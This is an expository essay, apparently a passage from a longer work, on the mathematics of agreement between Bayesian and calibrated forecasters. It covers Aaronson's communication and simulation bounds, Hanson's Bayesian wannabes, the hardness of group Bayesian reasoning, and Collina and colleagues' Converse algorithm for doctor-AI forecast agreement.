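The gap does close for one class of questions, those that meet a condition Frongillo and colleagues call rectangle substitutes. Roughly, this means that one party's information is worth no more to someone who already has the other party's than to someone who doesn't. This must hold whatever the parties have already told each other.

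Under the condition, two rounded estimates of order log(1/epsilon) bits each are enough for agreement when delta is fixed. Once Alice announces her estimate, rounded to a few decimal places, the rest of what she knows would barely change the estimate of Charlie, the onlooker in the two-bit protocol. The condition implies that it would barely change Bob's estimate on average either, so he is already close to the estimate that the two would reach by pooling everything they know. He then announces his own rounded estimate, which brings Alice close to the pooled estimate by the same reasoning. The example with x + y just meets the condition, because learning x improves an estimate of the sum by the same amount whether or not one knows y. The lower limit therefore has the right order within this class.

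The coin chain violates the condition as strongly as possible, because y₁ determines the product x₁y₁ for someone who knows x₁ but gives no information about it to someone who doesn't. If some question forces every protocol to use a number of bits polynomial in 1/epsilon, the parties' information about it must be more useful combined than separately, as it is in the chain.

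## Computing the messages by simulating the other party

The bounds so far count messages and bits, and assume that Alice and Bob can compute what to say. If each of them holds 10,000 bits, even Alice's first estimate is an average over the 2^10,000 strings that Bob might hold. To learn from his reply, she also needs to know what he would have said for each of those strings. That depends on how he would have interpreted her announcement, which in turn depends on what she would have announced if she had held a different string.

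Random sampling solves the first part of the problem. If Alice draws 1,000 of Bob's possible strings at random and averages the quantity over them, she will be within 0.05 of the exact average at least 98% of the time, however long the strings are. But after Bob replies, she has to average over only the strings consistent with his reply, and she may have no way to sample those directly. Aaronson found a way around this, but it takes a very large amount of computation.

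### Agents who fall short of the ideal

Hanson calls someone in Alice's position a Bayesian wannabe. Cowen and Hanson define a wannabe as an agent with limited computing power that can imagine what it would believe as an ideal Bayesian and wants its actual estimates to be as close as possible to those beliefs.

*For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (Hanson, 2003) proves that two wannabes with a common prior cannot attribute a disagreement to private information alone, even if they make errors of any kind and those errors vary with the evidence. The proof requires them to agree that their estimates satisfy certain easily computed consistency conditions. If they then knowingly disagree about some quantity, they must also knowingly disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error, meaning how far an agent's estimates tend to lie from the ideal ones. That average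 is the same in every state, so private evidence about the true state is irrelevant to it.

Hanson's thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, contains an earlier version of the result and describes two jurors at the O.J. Simpson trial. If they share a prior and knowingly differ over the chance that Simpson did it, they must also differ over how biased their judgements are on average, and nothing either juror saw at the trial could settle that second dispute. Hanson compares them to two people who always use different values of pi and know it.

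Hanson's result shows where the disagreement lies but, as Aaronson points out, it does not suggest a protocol by which wannabes who agree about everything state-independent could come to agree about the rest.

### A test of good faith

Agreement between wannabes can be trivial. If Alice and Bob both ignore their evidence and say 1/3, they agree before they begin. If Bob insists on 2/3 instead, which is equally justified, no conversation will make them agree. Aaronson therefore wants the parties to make a good-faith effort to reason as Bayesians, and he proposes a test that he considers sufficient proof of that effort.

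In the test, a referee with unlimited computing power sees the true state, including everything Alice and Bob know, and a full transcript of their conversation. The referee must decide whether the speakers were ideal Bayesians following the protocol or wannabes simulating it. The wannabes pass if, whatever rule the referee uses, the probability of the verdict "wannabes" differs by at most zeta between the two cases. Zeta can be as small as we like, say 0.00001. Aaronson appeals to Turing's argument that a perfect simulation of thinking is thinking.

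Bob sees less than the referee does, so if Alice passes, he could not tell from her messages that she was simulating, even with unlimited computing power. Telling him would hardly change his replies, since her messages are almost equally likely whether or not she is simulating.

The wannabes start with two abilities. Each can compute the quantity from a complete state. Each can also take any string that Alice might hold and sample a string for Bob, using the probabilities she would assign before the conversation, and can do the same with the roles reversed. Aaronson treats these abilities as subroutines, which need only be approximate, and measures the amount of computation by the number of times the parties call them. Without them, he argues, it is hard to see how the parties could form an estimate even before they started talking.

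Aaronson considers one part of this debatable, the assumption that Alice can draw from Bob's beliefs as well as her own. He argues that Aumann's theorem already assumes she knows what Bob would consider possible in each state, and that people do something similar whenever they try to work out what someone else is thinking. But knowing which strings are possible doesn't mean she can draw one quickly. Suppose Alice's string is Bob's string scrambled by a code that is easy to apply but hard to reverse. To draw a string for Bob, she would have to break the code. Aaronson's count of subroutine calls doesn't include this work.

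### Adding noise to the messages

No efficient simulation of the two-bit protocol could always pass the test. For some quantities and priors, Alice's exact estimate is nearly always extremely close to the threshold for saying "high", sometimes above it and sometimes below. Aaronson describes such an estimate as lying on a knife-edge. An ideal Bayesian still gets the message right every time, but a simulation relies on sampling, and sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples. If the estimate is 2^-50 from the threshold, Alice needs about 2^100 samples to know which side it is on.

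He solves the problem by changing the protocol for everyone, including ideal Bayesians. Before sending an estimate, a party rounds it to a fixed number of binary digits and adds a random error between −w and w, where w is between epsilon/50 and epsilon/40. The error has a triangular distribution, in which zero is the most likely value and the probability falls linearly to zero at −w and w.

This noise hides small mistakes. If w is 0.002 and Alice's sampled estimate is off by 0.00002, her message comes from a triangle shifted by a hundredth of its half-width, which gives the referee an advantage of at most one percentage point. The triangle's sloping sides also matter, because if all errors between −w and w were equally likely, a listener who slightly misjudged the sender's estimate could treat a possible message as impossible.

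Ideal Bayesians who add this noise still reach (epsilon, delta)-agreement after at most 2/(delta × epsilon²) messages, twice the limit for the standard protocol. Aaronson's proof again follows Charlie, the onlooker. After Alice speaks, Charlie's estimate is within 4w of hers, and after Bob replies, it is within 4w of his. If Alice and Bob differ by more than epsilon, Bob's reply must move Charlie's estimate by more than epsilon − 8w, which is at least 0.8 × epsilon. As long as the probability of such a disagreement is at least delta, each reply raises the mean square of Charlie's estimate by at least 0.64 × delta × epsilon². The limit follows because the mean square cannot exceed 1.

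### The sampling tree

Before the conversation starts, each party privately builds a tree of guesses. Bob first draws K strings that Alice might hold, and each one starts a branch. In each branch, he draws K strings that Alice would think he might hold if she held that branch's string. Under each of those, he draws K strings that he would think Alice might hold if he held that string, and so on down the tree.

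Two levels are enough to interpret one message. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a whole number from 0 to 10, all equally likely, and want to estimate the sum of their numbers divided by 20. Alice has 8. Bob's number averages 5, so her estimate is (8 + 5)/20 = 0.65, and after adding noise she sends 0.62. Bob has 4. Let K be 3 and w be 0.1, which is far more than the protocol allows but makes the effect of the noise visible.

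| First level: Alice's number | Second level: numbers she might attribute to Bob | Her estimate in this branch | Weight after she sends 0.62 | Quantity, given that Bob has 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2, 5, 8 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 3, 7, 8 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 7 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

Bob computes Alice's estimate in each branch by averaging over the second level. In the first branch, for example, he averages 11/20, 14/20 and 17/20. He then weights each branch by how likely she would be to send 0.62 in it. The weight is 1 if her estimate there equals the message, and it falls to 0 if they differ by w or more. His new estimate is the weighted average of the last column, 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.50, or 0.53. Before her message, when the branches had equal weights, his estimate was 0.48. An ideal Bayesian in his place would have moved from 0.45 to 0.57. Bob therefore moves in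 the right direction, but three branches are too few for accuracy.

Bob keeps the same tree for the whole conversation. When Alice speaks again, he multiplies the weight of each branch by a second factor, which depends on what she would have said on that branch after hearing his reply. To work out what she would have said, he must weight the numbers on the second level by how well each fits the reply he actually sent. Doing so requires the third and fourth levels of the tree. A conversation of R messages needs R levels, and so K + K² + … + K^R samples.

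### The cost of the simulation

K has to be large because the messages eliminate most of the branches. If Bob gave a message probability q, he needs about 1/q branches to find one in which Alice could have sent it. Very improbable messages are rarely sent, but the tree is so large that the actual messages will look almost impossible in some branches. Aaronson therefore has to show that errors in those branches do not spread to the top of the tree.

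His proof allows for each level of the tree magnifying the errors of the level below, so it sets K on the order of (11/w)^(R²)/zeta² to keep the referee's advantage to at most zeta. The tree has about K^R samples, so the exponent in the sample count contains R³. Since R is about 2/(delta × epsilon²), the number of subroutine calls is exponential in 1/(delta³ × epsilon⁶).

This formula does not depend on the length of the parties' strings. But with epsilon and delta both at 1/2, Aaronson finds that the simulation takes more than 2^36,864 calls, a number with over 11,000 digits. The conversation would take 16 messages of about 30 bits each. The table compares this number of calls with the number for an improved procedure, where the exponent is only 1/(delta × epsilon²) and the base is set to 2 for illustration.

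| Epsilon and delta | Limit on messages | Subroutine calls | Calls if the number fell to 2^(1/(delta × epsilon²)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 16 | more than 2^36,864 | 2^8 |
| 1/4 | 128 | about 2^(23 million) | 2^64 |
| 1/10 | 2,000 | about 2^(99 billion) | 2^1,000 |

Critics online have objected that a protocol is hardly efficient if its messages take exponential time to produce. One added that even a version practical for computers would be too hard for people, most of whom can't multiply three-digit numbers in their heads.

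Aaronson concedes that the procedure is impractical but expects it to improve. He notes that the first polynomial-time algorithm for a problem often has a very long running time, such as n^40, and that researchers can usually lower the exponent. He conjectures that the exponent here could fall to order 1/(delta² × epsilon⁴) or even 1/(delta × epsilon²).

The limit of 16 messages is easy to cut to four. It allows the mean square of Charlie's estimate to rise by 1, but the rise is at most 1/4, as in the standard protocol. The exponent grows with the cube of the number of messages, so it falls by a factor of 64, from 36,864 to 576, ignoring smaller factors that matter more in so short a conversation. But 2^576 calls are still far beyond any computer. Even under Aaronson's most hopeful conjecture, a tolerance of 1/10 would remain out of reach, as the last column of the table shows. To be practical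 at that tolerance, the procedure would need a number of calls polynomial in 1/epsilon and 1/delta, and Aaronson lists this as an open problem.

He also replies that the simulation takes so much computation only because he never assumed that the parties could sample states that fit the messages they had heard, so they have to draw a huge number of states in advance and keep the few that fit. He argues that real agents can probably do somewhat better, since they can already sample when the conversation starts and have presumably had other conversations before. If the parties could sample perfectly from the states that fit, Alice could replace the tree with fresh samples after each message, and the computation would be polynomial.

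For now, parties who can put everything they know into messages can do far less work by exchanging their strings and computing the quantity once. If each holds a billion bits, this takes two billion bits of communication, which is a lot but negligible beside the simulation's 2^576 calls. The simulation makes sense only for parties who would accept almost any amount of computation to reduce communication.

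### Modelling a mind as large as one's own

In Aumann's framework, the state of the world includes the parties' mental states. Aaronson sees a difficulty here that resembles the diagonal arguments of Gödel and Turing. If Alice's and Bob's brains store n bits each, they might need more than n bits to reason about all the states those brains could be in.

He does not resolve the puzzle but gives some reasons to think it is less serious than it looks. Only a tiny part of each brain is likely to matter to the conversation, which leaves room for reasoning about the other person. Sampling also reduces the number of brain states that each person has to consider. Finally, the more indirect a piece of knowledge is, the fewer ways there are to obtain it. For example, Alice may have little idea what evidence shaped Bob's opinions about the world, but she probably has a good idea what shaped his opinions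 about her opinions of his opinions.

The point about sampling is weak at the tree's present size, because 2^36,864 entries would not fit into any brain. The point about indirect knowledge is more promising, but the procedure doesn't use it. Bob draws K samples under every guess, at every depth of the tree. If the deeper levels really offer fewer possibilities, a tree that narrowed with depth might take much less computation.

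### Reasoning in groups

Aaronson hopes that agents can often draw states that fit what they have heard. In a group, drawing such states can be the hardest part. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies a network of Bayesians with a common prior who want to know which of two states the world is in. Each receives a private signal, independent of the others given the state. In every round, they all announce which state they consider more likely, as in repeated votes by a jury or a papal conclave, but each hears only certain neighbours.

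The first two rounds are easy to compute, because the opening announcements reveal the neighbours' signals and each agent then adds up the evidence. From the third round, an agent has to allow for the possibility that several neighbours may have been listening to the same person, or to the agent itself. Hązła and colleagues prove that choosing the right announcement in the third round is already NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as thousands of well-known problems that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time. The result also holds if agents announce their full probabilities.

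*Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) shows that the difficulty grows with further rounds. When agents announce only their best guess, computing that guess becomes PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. One such problem is deciding who wins a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula.

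The proof begins with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to N variables meets every condition on a list. In the network, certain agents' private signals represent the variables' values. The announcements one observer has heard leave two possibilities. Either an agent called the evaluator received a 1 and the variables may have any values, or the evaluator received a 0 and the values meet every condition. The probabilities are set so that even one solution outweighs all 2^N assignments in the first case. The observer should therefore be almost certain of one state of the world if a solution exists and of the other if none does.

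Aaronson's noise cannot help here, because even a rough estimate that can tell a probability near 0 from one near 1 would solve the puzzle.

Hązła and colleagues write that their result "hints at a computational explanation" for why honest people disagree. The proofs cover networks but not two people talking to each other. They concern the worst case, and the researchers do not claim that such networks are common. However, the computation takes polynomial time in certain transitive networks, where everyone also hears whoever their neighbours hear, and in a model where the signals follow normal distributions and agents announce their full beliefs.

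The proofs also don't contradict Aaronson's theorem, even though these agents meet his assumptions and can easily sample states before anyone speaks. His simulation only has to work with high probability over the prior, and the announcements that pose the 3-SAT puzzle are exponentially unlikely. But his method would also be slow for ordinary announcements in a large group. If an agent hears 100 roughly independent yes-or-no votes at once, that combination of votes has a probability of perhaps 2^-100, so the agent would need about 2^100 samples to find one state that fits.

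### From complexity to priors

Aaronson concluded that complexity was not a major barrier to agreement. He attributed persistent disagreement to a failure of the common-prior assumption rather than to dishonesty, irrationality or indifference to truth. He later told The Philosophical Muser, in *An Evening With The Philosophical Muser #9*, that his results were strong evidence that neither the amount of information nor the computation should keep people from agreeing.

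He thinks real people obviously lack a common prior. Five-year-olds at Sunday school do not update a shared distribution over religions, because the teaching partly sets their priors. He asks whether the assumption is still a useful idealisation, and gives two reasons why it is not. One is that if you are not really the same person you were at two months old, it is unclear why your beliefs must come from updating that infant's prior.

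The other is that nothing seems able to determine what the common prior is. Shared human genes can't, because a prior that covers everything must give some probability to having the experiences of a five-legged extraterrestrial. You and the extraterrestrial would have had no reason to think differently before learning which being each of you would become, so it should share your prior too. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a mathematical answer, a prior that gives a sequence of experiences a higher probability if a shorter computer program can generate it. Aaronson objects that when events are about equally complex, their probabilities would depend mainly on the choice of programming language.

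Hanson argues the opposite, that rational people should ask how they came to have their priors, using a "pre-prior" over all the priors they might have had, and should not favour their own priors merely because they are theirs. The essay *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* partly agrees. It finds it reasonable to average your beliefs with someone else's if you differ only through genetic chance, but not to average your values, though the line between beliefs and values is blurred.

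Aaronson answers that Alice can calculate what she would believe under Bob's prior without adopting that belief. His example is Shakespeare's Julius Caesar, who goes out on the Ides of March because he believes he is in no particular danger. Caesar does not base this belief on evidence. On Aaronson's reading, he gives his own murder a low prior probability because a man who gave it a high one would not be Caesar. Aaronson concludes that there may be more than one rational prior, not that every prior is rational.

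His theorems only partly support this conclusion. The bound on messages rules out the explanation that people with a common prior would need to exchange nearly everything they know to agree. The bound on computation is much weaker evidence. It shows that the number of calls need not grow with the parties' knowledge, but a procedure that takes 2^36,864 steps cannot show that people have enough computing power to agree. Hanson's theorem about wannabes also leaves open the possibility that people disagree because they lack computing power, since it traces the wannabes' disagreements to computation or priors without determining which.

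The size of the bound is also not evidence that computational limits keep people from agreeing. Aaronson has no matching lower bound, so a much faster simulation may exist. Parties might also reach an honest agreement without simulating Bayesians, for instance by meeting calibration conditions. His case against the common prior therefore rests on the arguments about identity and the origin of priors, whose strength doesn't depend on how much computation the simulation takes.

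## Calibration in place of Bayesian rationality

Aaronson's bound holds because each substantial disagreement makes the next estimate more accurate. Bayesian reasoning from a correct prior ensures this, but a much weaker condition is enough. Collina and colleagues instead require that, over many cases, each party's forecasts be right on average, even when we count only the cases where the other party had just sent a particular message. Simple algorithms can meet this requirement without a prior, and two parties who meet it agree about as quickly as Aaronson's Bayesians.

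### One patient a day

The running example is a doctor who works with a diagnostic model. The model was trained on data from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The doctor and the model therefore have access to different features of the same patient, where a feature is any piece of information that a forecast can use.

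Suppose a model and a doctor see one patient a day and want to estimate the probability that the patient has a certain illness. Each round is one message. In round 1 the model sends a forecast between 0 and 1, and in round 2 the doctor reads it and replies with her own. They continue in turn until a forecast is within epsilon of the one before it. That last forecast becomes their joint forecast. A test then reveals the outcome, which is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise. On later days both can use the record of past conversations and outcomes.

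In Aaronson's theorem, delta is a probability under a prior that may be wrong about the world, whereas here it is a share of the days that actually occur. The results don't assume that the patients come from a fixed population, and they hold even if an opponent who has read the whole record chooses each patient.

Stopping is easier here than it is for two Bayesians. The doctor and the model can stop as soon as their forecasts are close, because agreement depends only on the last two messages. The recipient of the last message might give a different forecast after receiving it, but has no further turn.

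### Calibration at each step of a conversation

A calibrated forecaster's 30% forecasts come true 30% of the time. Conversation calibration applies this test at each round, separately for each message that the other party might just have sent. For the model, the exact condition is that for every odd round k after the first, and for all values v and v′,

sum of (v − outcome) = 0,

where the sum runs over the days on which the doctor's forecast in round k − 1 was v′ and the model's forecast in round k was v. The doctor must meet the same condition in even rounds. For example, if we collect all the days on which the doctor's forecast was 30% and the model then replied with 60%, exactly 60% of those patients must turn out to be ill.

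Real forecasts rarely repeat exactly, so in practice we group similar ones. *Collaborative Prediction via Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Goel, 2025) gives an example in which the human speaks first, saying 22% on one day and 25% on another, and the model replies with 49% and 52%. Over many days with similar pairs of forecasts, the outcome should be positive about half the time.

The next table shows exact conversation calibration over forty days, in four groups of ten.

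| Group of ten days | Model, round 1 | Doctor, round 2 | Model, round 3 | Patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 8 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 |

The doctor meets the condition in round 2. She replies with 0.5 both to the model's prediction of 0.2 in groups A and B and to its prediction of 0.8 in groups C and D, and 10 of the 20 patients are ill in each case. The model meets the condition in round 3. It replies to her 0.5 with 0.7 in groups A and C, where 14 of 20 patients are ill, and with 0.3 in groups B and D, where 6 of 20 are ill.

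A Bayesian in the model's place would do better by also taking the opening message into account, and would send 0.6 in group A and 0.8 in group C. Conversation calibration does not require this, because it depends only on the current forecast and the message just before it. This makes the condition practical. If each message can take ten values, there are only 100 combinations of two successive messages to check at each round, whereas a conversation of 20 messages has 10^20 possible transcripts, almost none of which would occur twice.

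The condition also does not require a prior, a probability distribution over patients or a particular forecasting method. The model's opening forecasts can even be uncalibrated, as in the table, where half of the patients with a forecast of 0.2 are ill. Conversation calibration is a weaker requirement than Bayesian rationality, because a Bayesian with a correct prior meets it over a long enough run of days, however the other party behaves.

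### Why calibrated parties agree

Take all the days on which the model's forecast was v′ and the doctor replied with v. If she is conversation-calibrated, the outcomes on those days average v. Among constant forecasts, the average outcome has the lowest squared error, and any other constant does worse by the square of its distance from that average. The model's average squared error on these days is therefore higher than the doctor's by (v′ − v)². The same is true for every pair of values, so over all days

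fall in average squared error = average of (v − v′)².

This is the counterpart of the Pythagorean identity behind Aaronson's bound, with averages over actual days instead of over a prior. In the table, the average squared error is 0.34 for the model's opening forecasts, 0.25 for the doctor's replies and 0.21 for the model's forecasts in round 3. The error falls by 0.3² and then 0.2², the squares of the gaps between successive forecasts. If the doctor then repeats the model's 0.7 or 0.3, she is still conversation-calibrated, and they agree in round 4. A Bayesian who remembered the opening message would have reached an average squared error of 0.20.

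Now suppose that after some round, the two latest forecasts still differ by at least epsilon on more than a delta share of all days. Each of those days contributes at least epsilon² to the average squared gap. Days on which the parties have already agreed keep their final forecast and contribute nothing. So this round has lowered the average squared error by more than delta × epsilon². The error starts at 1 at most and cannot fall below 0, so this can happen in at most

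1/(delta × epsilon²)

rounds. On all but a delta share of days, the doctor and the model therefore agree within about that many rounds, as in Aaronson's theorem.

The limit is lower if the model starts out reasonably accurate. If its opening forecasts have an average squared error of 0.2, there can be at most 0.2/(delta × epsilon²) such rounds. With epsilon and delta both at 0.1, the limit is 200 rounds instead of 1,000.

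Longer conversations also bring larger gains in accuracy. If at least a fraction delta of days reach round k, the average squared error by then is lower than that of either party's first forecast by about k × delta × epsilon². For instance, if a tenth of conversations reach round 50 and epsilon is 0.1, the average squared error falls by about 0.05. This is an average over all days, so a long conversation about one patient may still make that patient's forecast worse. The doctor also sends her first forecast after reading the model's, so the theorem does not compare the result with what she would have predicted alone.

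### Measuring small errors in calibration

No algorithm can guarantee perfect calibration against every sequence of outcomes, so the theorem has to allow for errors. Collina and colleagues sort the other party's last message into ranges of equal width, such as 0.30 to 0.31, and require approximate calibration within each range.

The usual way to measure calibration error is to group the days by forecast, find the absolute difference between the sum of the forecasts and the sum of the outcomes in each group, and add up these differences. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, point out that this measure can jump when the forecasts hardly change. Suppose we forecast whether one patient a day is ill, 500 of 1,000 patients are ill, and every forecast is exactly 1/2, so the error is zero. If we change each forecast by a different amount smaller than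 a millionth, each day becomes its own group and the error jumps to about 500.

Distance to calibration does not have this problem. It is the smallest change, summed over all days, that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. In the example it is below 0.001, because changing every forecast to 1/2 is enough.

This measure suits the agreement proof because small changes in forecasts cause only small changes in squared error. If a sequence is at distance D from calibration, moving to the nearest calibrated sequence changes the total squared error by at most 2D, though Collina and colleagues' proof uses a looser limit of 3D. The argument from the exact case then still works, with a small loss at each round. The limit on the number of rounds becomes 1/(delta × epsilon² − beta), where beta combines the losses from the width of the ranges and from both parties' calibration errors. For suitable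 algorithms, beta approaches zero as the number of days grows.

Distance to calibration is also easier to keep small. Over T days, the classic methods keep the usual calibration error to order T^(2/3), and no method can guarantee order √T against every sequence of outcomes. Qiao and Zheng proved that some forecaster can guarantee a distance to calibration of order √T, but computing its forecasts by their method requires solving a game of size doubly exponential in T. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) later gave an algorithm simple enough to run by hand.

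### Almost-One-Step-Ahead

The algorithm is called Almost-One-Step-Ahead and applies to outcomes that are either 0 or 1. It uses only the forecasts 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1, where m is about √T. It keeps a tally for each of these forecasts, starting from zero. Each day has four steps:

1. Find two neighbouring forecasts such that the lower one's tally is zero or negative and the upper one's is zero or positive.
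2. Send either of the two.
3. When the outcome arrives, credit the day to the upper forecast if the outcome is 1 and to the lower forecast if it is 0.
4. Add the credited forecast, minus the outcome, to that forecast's tally.

Suppose m is 4 and the algorithm starts with the pair 0.5 and 0.75. If it sends 0.5 and the patient is ill, the day counts toward 0.75, whose tally becomes 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. The next day, 0.75 can therefore be the lower member of a pair with 1. If the algorithm then sends 0.75 and the patient is healthy, the day counts toward 0.75 again, and its tally rises to 0.5. On the third day, 0.75 can be the upper member of a pair with 0.5.

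A suitable pair always exists. The tally for the forecast 0 is never positive and the tally for the forecast 1 is never negative, so the sign must change somewhere between them.

Every tally also stays between −1 and 1. When the outcome is 1, the credited forecast has a tally of zero or more, which falls by at most 1 that day. When the outcome is 0, the credited forecast has a tally of zero or less, which rises by at most 1.

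A forecaster who could see each outcome one step ahead and sent the credited forecasts would have a total calibration error of at most m + 1, one unit for each possible forecast. The real algorithm cannot see ahead, but each forecast it sends is within 1/m of the credited one, which adds at most T/m over T days. Its distance to calibration is therefore at most T/m + m + 1, or 2√T + 1 when m is √T. Over 10,000 days this bound is 201, about 0.02 per forecast.

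If nobody knows T in advance, the algorithm can restart with a finer grid each time the number of days doubles. This keeps the distance to order √T.

### Converse

Collina and colleagues' algorithm Converse can turn any trained model into a party that meets the condition. It runs a separate copy of Almost-One-Step-Ahead for each round and each range of the doctor's last message. A day goes as follows:

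- In round 1, Converse sends the trained model's forecast unchanged.
- In each later round, it finds the range that contains the doctor's last forecast and sends the forecast of the copy for that round and range.
- After the outcome arrives, it updates every copy that it used that day.

For example, suppose the trained model forecasts 0.2 for a patient, the doctor replies with 0.524, and the ranges are 0.01 wide. Converse then uses the copy for round 3 and the range from 0.52 to 0.53. This copy has a record of earlier patients for whom the doctor's forecast in round 2 was in the same range and the conversation continued. If about half of them were ill, Converse will usually send a forecast near 0.5.

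Each copy handles exactly the days on which the condition requires calibration, so its guarantee also applies to the conversation. Collina and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the doctor says and whatever the outcomes. They assume nothing about the trained model, which may be a neural network of any size.

Converse requires little computation. For each message, it looks up a copy and a pair of neighbouring forecasts, and after the outcome it changes one tally. It therefore avoids the enormous number of samples that Aaronson's simulation requires, but it needs a long record of past cases.

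### The price in days

The number of days depends on the width w of the ranges. Treating all messages in a range as equal can cost up to about w in average squared error at each round. Narrower ranges reduce this loss but leave each copy with fewer days, about w × T on average. The copy's distance to calibration is then of order √(w × T), which is 1/√(w × T) per day. The two losses are equal when w is 1/T^(1/3), and each is then also about 1/T^(1/3). For the argument to work, they must be smaller than the gain of delta × epsilon² from each round of disagreement. T must therefore be of order

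(1/(delta × epsilon²))³ = 1/(epsilon⁶ × delta³).

With the constant from Collina and colleagues' proof, (24/(delta × epsilon²))³ days are enough. With that many days, the losses use up half of each round's gain, so the limit on the number of messages is 2/(delta × epsilon²).

| Epsilon and delta | Limit on messages | Ranges for the other party's last message | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 16 | 192 | 7.1 million |
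| 1/4 | 128 | 1,536 | 3.6 billion |
| 1/10 | 2,000 | 24,000 | 14 trillion |

At one patient a day, 14 trillion days is about 38 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. A network of hospitals that handled a million cases a day would still need about 38,000 years. These figures are too low for Almost-One-Step-Ahead, because the constant of 24 assumes a distance to calibration of √T. With a distance of 2√T, the constant is 36 and the number of days more than triples.

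The figures are upper limits, so the parties may start to agree reliably much sooner. But a better calibration algorithm cannot change how the limit grows. Ji and Gu (2026) proved in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that for every forecaster there is a sequence of outcomes on which the expected distance to calibration is at least of order √T.

Qiao and Zheng showed that a forecaster predicting fair coin tosses can offset past errors by shading later forecasts slightly up or down, so that the expected distance from calibration grows only as a power of log T. Coin tosses therefore do not force an error of order √T, even though the number of heads typically differs from T/2 by about that much.

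Ji and Gu's opponent makes these corrections cause errors of their own. If the outcomes so far have been higher than the forecasts, the opponent raises the chance that the next outcome is 1. To make up the difference, the forecaster must forecast above even this raised chance, so its high forecasts are too high on average. In the same way, its low forecasts are too low. If the forecaster lets the difference grow instead, the opponent eventually repeats the same outcome for all the remaining days, so the forecaster can never make it up.

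The result settles how quickly this method can reach agreement in the worst case. If an algorithm's distance to calibration grows as T^a, the number of days required by Collina and colleagues' argument is of order (1/(delta × epsilon²))^((2 − a)/(1 − a)). The exponent is 3 when a is 1/2. The best lower bound before Ji and Gu's was T^(1/3), which left open an exponent as low as 2.5. With the usual measure of calibration error and its classic rate of T^(2/3), the exponent would be 4.

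A hospital may need far fewer days than the worst case, because no opponent is choosing its patients. A different way of turning calibration into agreement might also need fewer days.

### If the doctor is not calibrated

Converse ensures that the model is conversation-calibrated, but the theorem requires the same of the doctor. With epsilon and delta at 0.1, the calculation in the table assumes that she is nearly calibrated on average across 24,000 ranges of the model's last message, in every round where she speaks. This is a demanding standard for anyone forecasting by judgement.

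If she falls short of it, part of the guarantee still holds. From round 3 onwards, each of the model's forecasts has, on average, no more squared error than the doctor's preceding message, apart from the small losses in beta. But the doctor's next reply can undo the improvement. Suppose 30% of patients are ill and she says 0.6 for all of them, whatever the model sends. Converse will learn to reply with about 0.3, and the two will never agree.

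The model's opening forecast has no such protection. In this example, suppose the trained model is nearly perfect, so its opening forecast is close to 1 for ill patients and close to 0 for healthy ones. In round 3, Converse uses only the doctor's 0.6, which is the same for every patient, so its forecast is about 0.3 for all of them. Almost all the information in the opening forecast is then lost. Unless the doctor is calibrated, it would have been better to keep the opening forecast.

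*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a protocol in which the human and the AI each propose a set of possible answers in every round, and the human decides when to stop. The protocol places requirements only on the AI's sets and makes no assumption about how the human revises theirs. The goal is to make the AI's sets as useful as possible to the human, whereas Collina and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the two parties' forecasts will come to agree.

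### What the model contributes after its first message

As written, Converse uses the patient's features, such as a scan or blood test, only in round 1. Its later forecasts depend on the round, the range of the doctor's last message and the outcomes of past cases, so the features affect them only through the doctor's replies.

This makes most conversations with a calibrated doctor very short, if similar patients keep arriving and she keeps forecasting in the same way. Among patients for whom she has just said 0.6, about 60% are ill. If Converse has no other information about them, the only forecast that can stay calibrated is about 0.6. So once it has enough data, it sends her own forecast back, and the conversation ends in round 3. The conversation can last longer while Converse is still learning, or if outcomes change over time in a way the record reveals, but the extra rounds don't come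 from the model adding information about the patient.

The coin game shows the loss in accuracy. Suppose the quantity in the game is the chance of some yes-or-no outcome. When all three coins showed heads and Bob said 5/6, Alice used her second coin to reach the correct value of 1. In Alice's place, Converse would ignore the second coin and repeat 5/6, because past outcomes have averaged 5/6 after Bob said 5/6. The conversation would then end. The average squared distance from the true value, over all states, would stop at 1/36 instead of falling to 0.

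Collina and colleagues also state their result for the case where both parties run Converse. The doctor speaks second, so the condition already applies to her first message. Nothing ensures that this message is calibrated if it comes from her own judgement. If a calibration algorithm produces it instead, it does not depend on anything she has observed about the patient, such as the reaction to touch, and the final forecast is just the trained model's opening forecast, corrected for systematic errors.

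"Collaboration" therefore overstates what Converse does. The model provides one informed opinion, and a calibrated doctor combines it with what she knows. Converse can then correct the doctor's systematic errors, if she has any, but it cannot respond to her with new evidence about the patient.

Conversation calibration does not itself require this. In the table of forty days, the model used its features in round 3 to separate groups A and C from groups B and D, and it was still conversation-calibrated. But the condition does not favor models that use their features. It even allows the trivial agreement that worried Aaronson, in which both parties always say 1/3, whenever a third of patients are ill.

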